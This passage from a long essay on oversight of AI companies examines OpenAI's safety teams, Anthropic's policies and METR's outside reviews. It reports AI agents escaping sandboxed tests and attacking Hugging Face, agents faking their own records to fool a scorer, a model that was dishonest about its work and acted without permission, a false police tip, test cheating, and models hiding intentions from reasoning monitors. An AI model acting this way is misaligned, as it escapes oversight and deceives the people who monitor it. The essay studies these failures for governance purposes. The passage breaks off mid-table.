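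OpenAI has since disbanded or reorganized several other teams. The list below draws on TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Team | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left; other research groups absorbed the work |
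| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment, which promoted OpenAI's stated mission | February 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams; leader Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, divided by subject |

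OpenAI's Preparedness team had also changed leaders often. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, held the post for about five months. By comparison, the director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years.

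In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In his memo, he also admitted that much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

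There is a reasonable case for placing safety specialists among the engineers. A central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, TNW points out, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers can object while a model is still being developed. Naval Reactors also makes its engineers responsible for safety, but it frees them from worrying about cost and schedule. Chen's memo, as reported, included no such separation for OpenAI's safety staff. A team inside the research organisation probably learns more than a separate one but also finds it harder to say no.

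The loss of one person can also matter. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not careful enough, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down. It had paused training or held back release for at least one recent model.

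### Releases that insiders held back

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. Saachi Jain, Heidecke's successor, said the model was worse than its predecessor because it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. The news came one day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often launched products.

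OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is the strongest public case of insiders stopping a release. Staff found the problem, the launch was close, and OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. It is unclear how much resistance they met, and the circumstances may have reduced it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) notes that Altman had joined calls for slower development that same month. OpenAI was also still dealing with a series of break-ins by its own AI agents, and the model's faults would have annoyed paying customers. A safety team may find it much harder to stop a model that users would love but that could help someone make a weapon.

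Anthropic's main example is Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. The company had the first in February 2026 but released none to the general public until June, when it had better safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to a small group of partners, who used the models to find and fix weaknesses in their defences. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead over its competitors by delaying the release, in a reply to a critic that thezvi reproduces in full.

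Amodei was defending the company's record, so his estimate of the sacrifice may be generous. He also lists Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions, which block so many harmless requests that competitors advertise their own looser rules. Both measures restricted a finished product, and most safety teams can't show that they have done as much. But Amodei describes the measures as choices by the company's leaders, and he mentions no officer, committee or trust that had to overrule him. They are evidence that a chief executive who is willing to restrict products is an effective overseer, but not of what would happen under one who isn't.

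### A committee with the power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the board set up in May 2024, could overrule an unwilling chief executive. Below it is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who advise on each launch. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company can be penalized for breaking under California law, does not give the group that job, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. The group's role therefore rests mainly on the company's own promise.

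The committee's powers have a firmer basis. OpenAI (2025) described it as able to delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it confirmed and extended these powers in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

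The committee's formal powers are similar to those that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended for an independent technical authority at NASA. The committee can stop a launch without proving that the model is dangerous or getting the chief executive's consent.

The committee has also used its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for delays twice, and had caused others by requesting more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. That may mean executives respect a committee they know can stop them, or that the delays were short and uncontroversial. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays are encouraging but weak evidence that the committee could get its way if executives resisted.

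Its bigger problem may be finding out what the company is doing. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them monitor it. In September 2026 Kolter was also the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board, though OpenAI had agreed to name a second such director by late October. The two directors it had added that summer both ran companies that were major OpenAI customers. They may be fair-minded, but on a question about a launch they would have to set aside their shareholders' interests in one meeting and weigh them in the next.

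### What internal monitoring missed

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got unauthorised internet access while taking cybersecurity tests in what should have been isolated environments. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and in July about 700 of them took part in an attack that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

People at OpenAI had noticed some warning signs, according to a timeline that Not For Private Gain compiled from the company's disclosures and press reports. As early as May, one team noticed agents talking to each other on an improvised message board but didn't understand what it meant. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI took about a week after the attack began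 to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. The attack happened without anyone having to overrule an objection. The staff who saw the early signs either did not know the full situation or were not alarmed enough, and the public does not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before July. A committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the damage, which the agents did during testing. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

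Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Risk reports and staff complaints to Anthropic's safety officer don't help with a problem no employee has noticed.

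Better monitoring can greatly shorten these delays. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A new monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, Mint reported. Insiders are much better placed than visitors to run such a system, because it needs constant access to everything the models do, but someone still has to check that it is switched on.

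### Anthropic's officer, trust and pause commitment

Anthropic's internal arrangements have produced fewer open disputes, and the best evidence about them is how the company changed its rules. The 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections at each level. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it had a model at level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for level 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The current policy did set general thresholds for level 4.

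The spokesperson disputed that the policy could change at any time. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a real procedure, but it awkwardly requires the officer both to enforce the policy and to help decide when to relax it. The trust cannot veto changes. It could replace directors who ignored it, though it was slow to obtain its full powers. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but six months after that date Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

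In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that a model's risks were under control. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. It also fits his "race to the top" strategy. He argues that a responsible company influences the industry far more when its models are among the best, and a company that stopped alone would soon lose that position.

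He may be right about the industry, but the change weakens insiders at Anthropic. Under the old commitment, an officer who wanted to halt a model could point to a rule, and colleagues who wanted to proceed had to show that it was satisfied. Without the rule, the officer has to argue in each case that stopping is justified, usually while competitors are about to launch. Rogoff's argument for a strict central banker counts against the change. Anthropic still requires the board and the trust to approve certain risk reports, which is a partial substitute.

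Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public left intact the trust's main power, which is to elect most of the board. That power has no end date, although it can be amended. The seven co-founders control almost everything else. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes how, through a holding company, they control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on other matters, until the number of co-founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

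This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but it does less to protect the trust from the founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the remaining founders would still hold most of the votes on other questions, and employees might side with them, as OpenAI's did with Altman. The trust has apparently never had a public fight with management, so it is unclear whether it would win one.

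### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had been working closely with outside evaluators, and they say that is why they lost their jobs. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read this text to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. A 2025 paper with Balesni and Korbak as lead authors and Wang as a co-author argued that companies should preserve this ability. In summer 2026, some AI developers were discussing new designs that would reason longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs.

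Inside OpenAI, Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, helped write a similar proposal, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. He says he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for that investigation. Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had helped promote a letter in which more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for slower development.

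On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

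The three say they were given different reasons. Korbak says managers told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. He adds that "talking to METR was my job". In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says he was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work, asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

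OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on October 9. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the note in full. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, but it told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once, that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, and that using Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the firings. A spokeswoman said the company did not object to Wang's access in itself.

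On the public evidence, either side could be right. A company investigating a leak about the design of its models has a legitimate reason to question people who sent disappearing messages to a suspect. Anthropic also keeps the architecture of its models from METR, so OpenAI's wish to protect such details is not unusual. But the three were among the most persistent internal critics of a design OpenAI was reportedly using, and they cannot rebut an alleged breach that nobody will describe. In an earlier case, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says that was a pretext for punishing him for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

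The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, asking the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and continue letting its safety researchers talk to outsiders. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with those outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, so the retreat Korbak had feared did not happen. But the terms restrict whom some assessors may talk to.

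CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but it's hard to imagine the dismissals having no such effect. Whichever side was right, employees could now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. The arrangement that did best in the earlier calculation, in which an insider passes everything to an outsider who reports to the board, depends on employees who don't hesitate. Precise rules would also help OpenAI, because it could name the rule someone had broken without revealing the secret.

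### Auditors and protected teams

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, aims to strengthen insiders without replacing them. It argues that AI companies should copy an arrangement common in large firms, where internal auditors are employees but are organisationally independent of senior management and report directly to the board. These auditors check whether the company's risk management works, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and can be a contact point for whistleblowers.

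Internal auditors would have been useful in several of these cases. Without being experts on AI, they could have found out before July 2026 whether a monitor was running on a dangerous test at OpenAI. They could also check how long the records of Anthropic's tests wait before somebody reads them. An audit office would give Kolter's committee the staff it seems to lack. Korbak might have been able to ask the office which channels he could use with METR, and the board could have had its own account of the leak investigation. Auditors would have contributed less to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which depended on how much dishonesty and overreach is too much.

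The weakness is that auditors also work for the company, and Boeing's certifying staff show how pay and promotion can silence people with a formal duty to someone else. Caputo would give safety teams some of the protections of independent government agencies. Governors of the US Federal Reserve, for example, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from the interest on its securities. Caputo suggests that an AI company could require its board to ratify appointments to the safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group, protect members against removal, and fund their work separately.

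A reserved budget would have suited Superalignment if it had guaranteed computing power as well as salaries. Protection against dismissal is a weaker remedy than it looks. All seven members of Mission Alignment kept jobs at OpenAI, but their team still ceased to exist, so the board would also need a say over closing or merging teams. A rule against dismissal without cause would not necessarily have saved the jobs of Balesni, Korbak and Wang, because OpenAI says it had cause, but it would have made the company prove that to someone other than the managers the three had criticised.

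Caputo acknowledges that protected teams slow decisions and take money from other work, and he thinks companies would still need outside regulation. A team that nobody can easily remove might also defend its own bad tests for years. That is a reason to let outsiders retest its work, and perhaps to protect auditors before protecting the people whose work they audit.

OpenAI's nonprofit could start overseeing the company's safety teams without any new law. Its agreement with the California Attorney General entitles it to whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about the amount. But nearly all of that board's members also sat on the company's board in September 2026, so mostly the same people would be on both sides of a disagreement.

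## The record of outside reviewers who visit AI companies

Outside reviewers are not party to such a disagreement, but for years AI companies gave them little access. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released the model in 2023. OpenAI did not let METR retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or test the final version, which was better at solving problems. A confidentiality agreement left METR with no right to warn anyone outside the company, and OpenAI had made no formal promise to take the results into account. METR has since asked people not to call this work, or its similar tests of Claude, an audit. In 2025 it still complained of limited time and access when it tested OpenAI's o3 model.

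### How much a visitor can see

A company can give outside reviewers a lot of one kind of access and little of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
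|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black box") | Asking questions and reading the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 ("grey box") | A partial view of the model's internal workings; retraining it on the evaluator's own examples | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large jump in ability |
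| AL3 ("white box") | A full view of the internal workings, with the ability to alter them | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports | A release decision that depends on the result |

Differences in access matter most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and may be able to estimate the rate from far fewer attempts. Retraining can also bring out knowledge that a model normally withholds.

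A short evaluation period limits what an evaluator can do. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. They can find obvious weaknesses, but finding no problems is only weak evidence that there are none. Longer evaluations cause delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and release something quite different from what the evaluator tested.

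Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They also worry that someone who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks with temporary accounts, on-site work and models that never leave the company's servers. Evaluators do face attacks, though. METR reported in an August 2026 notice in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, but it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

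### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also check a company's written argument that a model is safe, which takes less access to the model but more knowledge of the company. Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and similar models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or tampering with the training data of its successors.

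Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's criticism of it and samples of test data for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the report's argument depended on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this could keep the intentions but leave them out of its written reasoning.

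Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later explained publicly how it had dealt with the problem in several models. METR needed no special access to achieve this, because Anthropic already had the evidence and METR knew what to ask to get the company to look for it.

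METR took a good deal of what Anthropic told it on trust. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models, which mattered for judging whether the new model was likely to behave like the old ones. METR acknowledged that a company determined to game such a review could probably do so.

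METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but thought the company was overconfident on some points, chiefly because a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct, without writing them down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's objections.

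The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), was more critical. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6 for it. METR doubted the company's tests of the model's motives, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR's own measurements also gave some reason for concern, as it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for the previous model, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical for the two models.

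METR's other main objection was to how Anthropic had ruled out dangerous levels of ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed modest improvements could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

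METR dropped two significant and six minor objections because Anthropic revised the text of its report before METR finished its review. METR also recommended a safety reform that would have extended Anthropic's automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 10% of use to nearly all of it.

In May METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as anything under 50%, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen the most reassuring answer. Employees could also see from the title and introduction that the survey would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

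METR's March review repeated Anthropic's mistaken claim that all five people had changed their answers. Only through further correspondence with Anthropic did METR learn that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this (METR, 2026). Even an alert reviewer can repeat a company's mistake when the company holds the records.

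METR concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company on this evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It had made a similar allowance in March. Reviewers can use evidence from public use only after a release. A reviewer judging the same report before release might well have advised Anthropic to wait. Months of public use would also be a poor way to test a model that could do great harm in its first week.

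The reviews have continued to come late. Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR's reviews of two sections followed on October 20 and November 5. In the meantime, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The timing could be much more useful if the trust requested a review before each release.

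Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March and May reviews but did not. The only redaction was a rewording of one minor point in the March review. METR could say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

### A joint report on four companies

METR tried different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies could veto. They saw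 a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

In return, METR let any company withdraw without public notice until the company had approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. Under the Anthropic reviews, by contrast, a veto would have been visible.

METR also disclosed its other compromises. It rarely contested redactions and mentioned them only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with them. Each choice is defensible, but comparisons would probably put the most pressure on a company with weak safeguards, because customers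 and regulators could see that its rivals did better.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published a list of what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, the list included searching the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind and, for the most thorough investigations, removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changed. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a much narrower investigation.

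*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. The investigators, two METR staff and Greenblatt, were to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. As usual, METR accepted free access to the company's models, worth about $400,000 in this case, but no payment.

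OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, and the investigators ended up spending six.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected records of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more; the full contents of the agents' message board, late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | More time with the same material; answers about how staff had selected it | The main kinds of message, and that most of the relevant activity was probably missing |
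| August 15–16 | About 1,200 records, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the board | A nearly complete account, based on a little over 90% of activity on the board |

After the first visit, the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if their report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, explaining that the full set would take much longer to assemble.

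On the second visit, the reviewers measured the size of the gaps in the records. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15, but could find only three. In their next draft, they warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the reviewers back to see a fuller set.

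On the third visit, the investigators discovered that some agents had faked parts of their own records by appearing to run one command while running another. They found this in about 7% of the records, always in small tests, and the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer. If the investigators had written their report after the planned two days, they would have missed this and treated the records as more trustworthy than they were.

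This is the best evidence so far that a visiting reviewer can get more out of a company than it first chose to give. The investigators knew how to measure what was missing, and OpenAI faced the prospect of a public report describing the gap. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents had attacked another company, and a reviewer of an ordinary launch would have less leverage. The investigators also obtained only data. They could not press for a safety reform because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and repairs.

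Even with the fuller data, Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI, because one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for three people to read. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and it once failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule that out. A rival company's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

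The investigators quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim, so they paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from the cases they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The reviewers acknowledged in a footnote that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. The footnote is valuable evidence because overseers rarely admit that a wish to be invited back has influenced them. It doesn't show how large the influence was, and the advisers in the Pittsburgh experiments underestimated their own bias even when they knew they had one.

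OpenAI published its own account on the same day, August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. METR's investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, though readers could easily take the company's statement to mean that METR had endorsed the account.

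### The charge of false assurance

Some critics think outside reviews do more harm than good. A company decides who may come, what they see and how long they stay, and can then point to the visit as proof of its openness. Many evaluators used to work at the companies they now assess. Nobody has to act on a bad result unless a law forbids the release of a model that fails, and critics would rather see the money and talent go into campaigning for such laws. They also object that evaluators have to prove danger, as NASA's engineers had to, when companies should have to prove safety.

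METR usually answers that its main aim is to develop methods that governments and other auditors can use, and it has not claimed that its early work held companies to account. Defenders of evaluation add that lawmakers can more easily require outside tests if working ones already exist, and that some jurisdictions have now passed laws on AI. They make much the same point as Bloomfield about evaluators' ties to the companies, which is that the field is small. METR can also point out that its terms have improved. In 2023 it could not tell outsiders any of what it found, but by May 2026 it could publish a report on four companies without their approval.

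The critics are right that outside reviews have not restrained companies so far. METR's reviews from October 2025 to May 2026 all concerned models that were already in use, so they could not have delayed a launch. The critics are less convincing on the burden of proof, because in a risk report the company has to make the case for safety and the reviewer only has to find the weak points, which METR did. Naval Reactors withholds approval from a contractor whose case is inadequate, but when Anthropic's case was inadequate, the only result was that METR expected a correction to the description of a survey.

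A review can also give more false comfort if people repeat only its reassuring findings. METR concluded in its May review that the risk was very low but that Anthropic had not shown this, and a company would naturally prefer to quote the first conclusion. Some critics of the Hugging Face investigation want a neutral body with the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. Such a body would not need the company's invitation or have to worry about being invited back.

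## Evaluators given desks inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators left OpenAI in August 2026 after six days on site and needed another invitation to investigate further. The following month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators stay on site, with access like an employee's. How much this strengthens oversight depends on the two companies' contracts, which are very different.

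### The September pledges

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over computers across the whole internet.

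His plan started with evaluators inside every leading AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian states. Hosting evaluators was the only step Anthropic could take on its own, so it committed to that immediately.

Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess finished models and the processes that train them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". He cited bank supervisors as a precedent, although the New York Fed's examiners had deferred to the banks where they worked.

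Checking commitments matters to the rest of his plan because companies that agree to slow down need to know that their rivals are doing the same. An evaluator in each company could tell them. But a company that welcomes an evaluator to reassure its competitors might still object if the evaluator wanted to delay its next launch.

Sam Altman replied on X that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A month later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that neither pledge settled who would pay the evaluators or whom they would report to.

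### The October talks over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One existing contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside an AI company is confidential, such a clause can let the company veto publication.

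Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

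In a pilot that ended in August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected more transparency in future.

On October 14 METR proposed minimum conditions for this kind of work. Developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators should disclose redactions and limits on their access. The next day Anthropic announced its terms for METR, which largely met these conditions, as Reuters reported.

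The change is a small example of outsiders getting a company to give up some control. Anthropic had apparently begun to concede by October 8, before METR published its conditions and the press reported the dispute. Amodei's public promise may have helped most, since Anthropic couldn't easily refuse editorial freedom in a contract after praising it in an essay. METR was also hard to replace because Amodei had named it as the kind of evaluator he wanted.

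### Two teams of six

Anthropic gave desks and company laptops to six METR staff in October. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team, like METR's at Anthropic, has six people. The comparison below draws on Reuters, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, two UA.News articles (*Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* and *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*) and the announcements quoted by thezvi.

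| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
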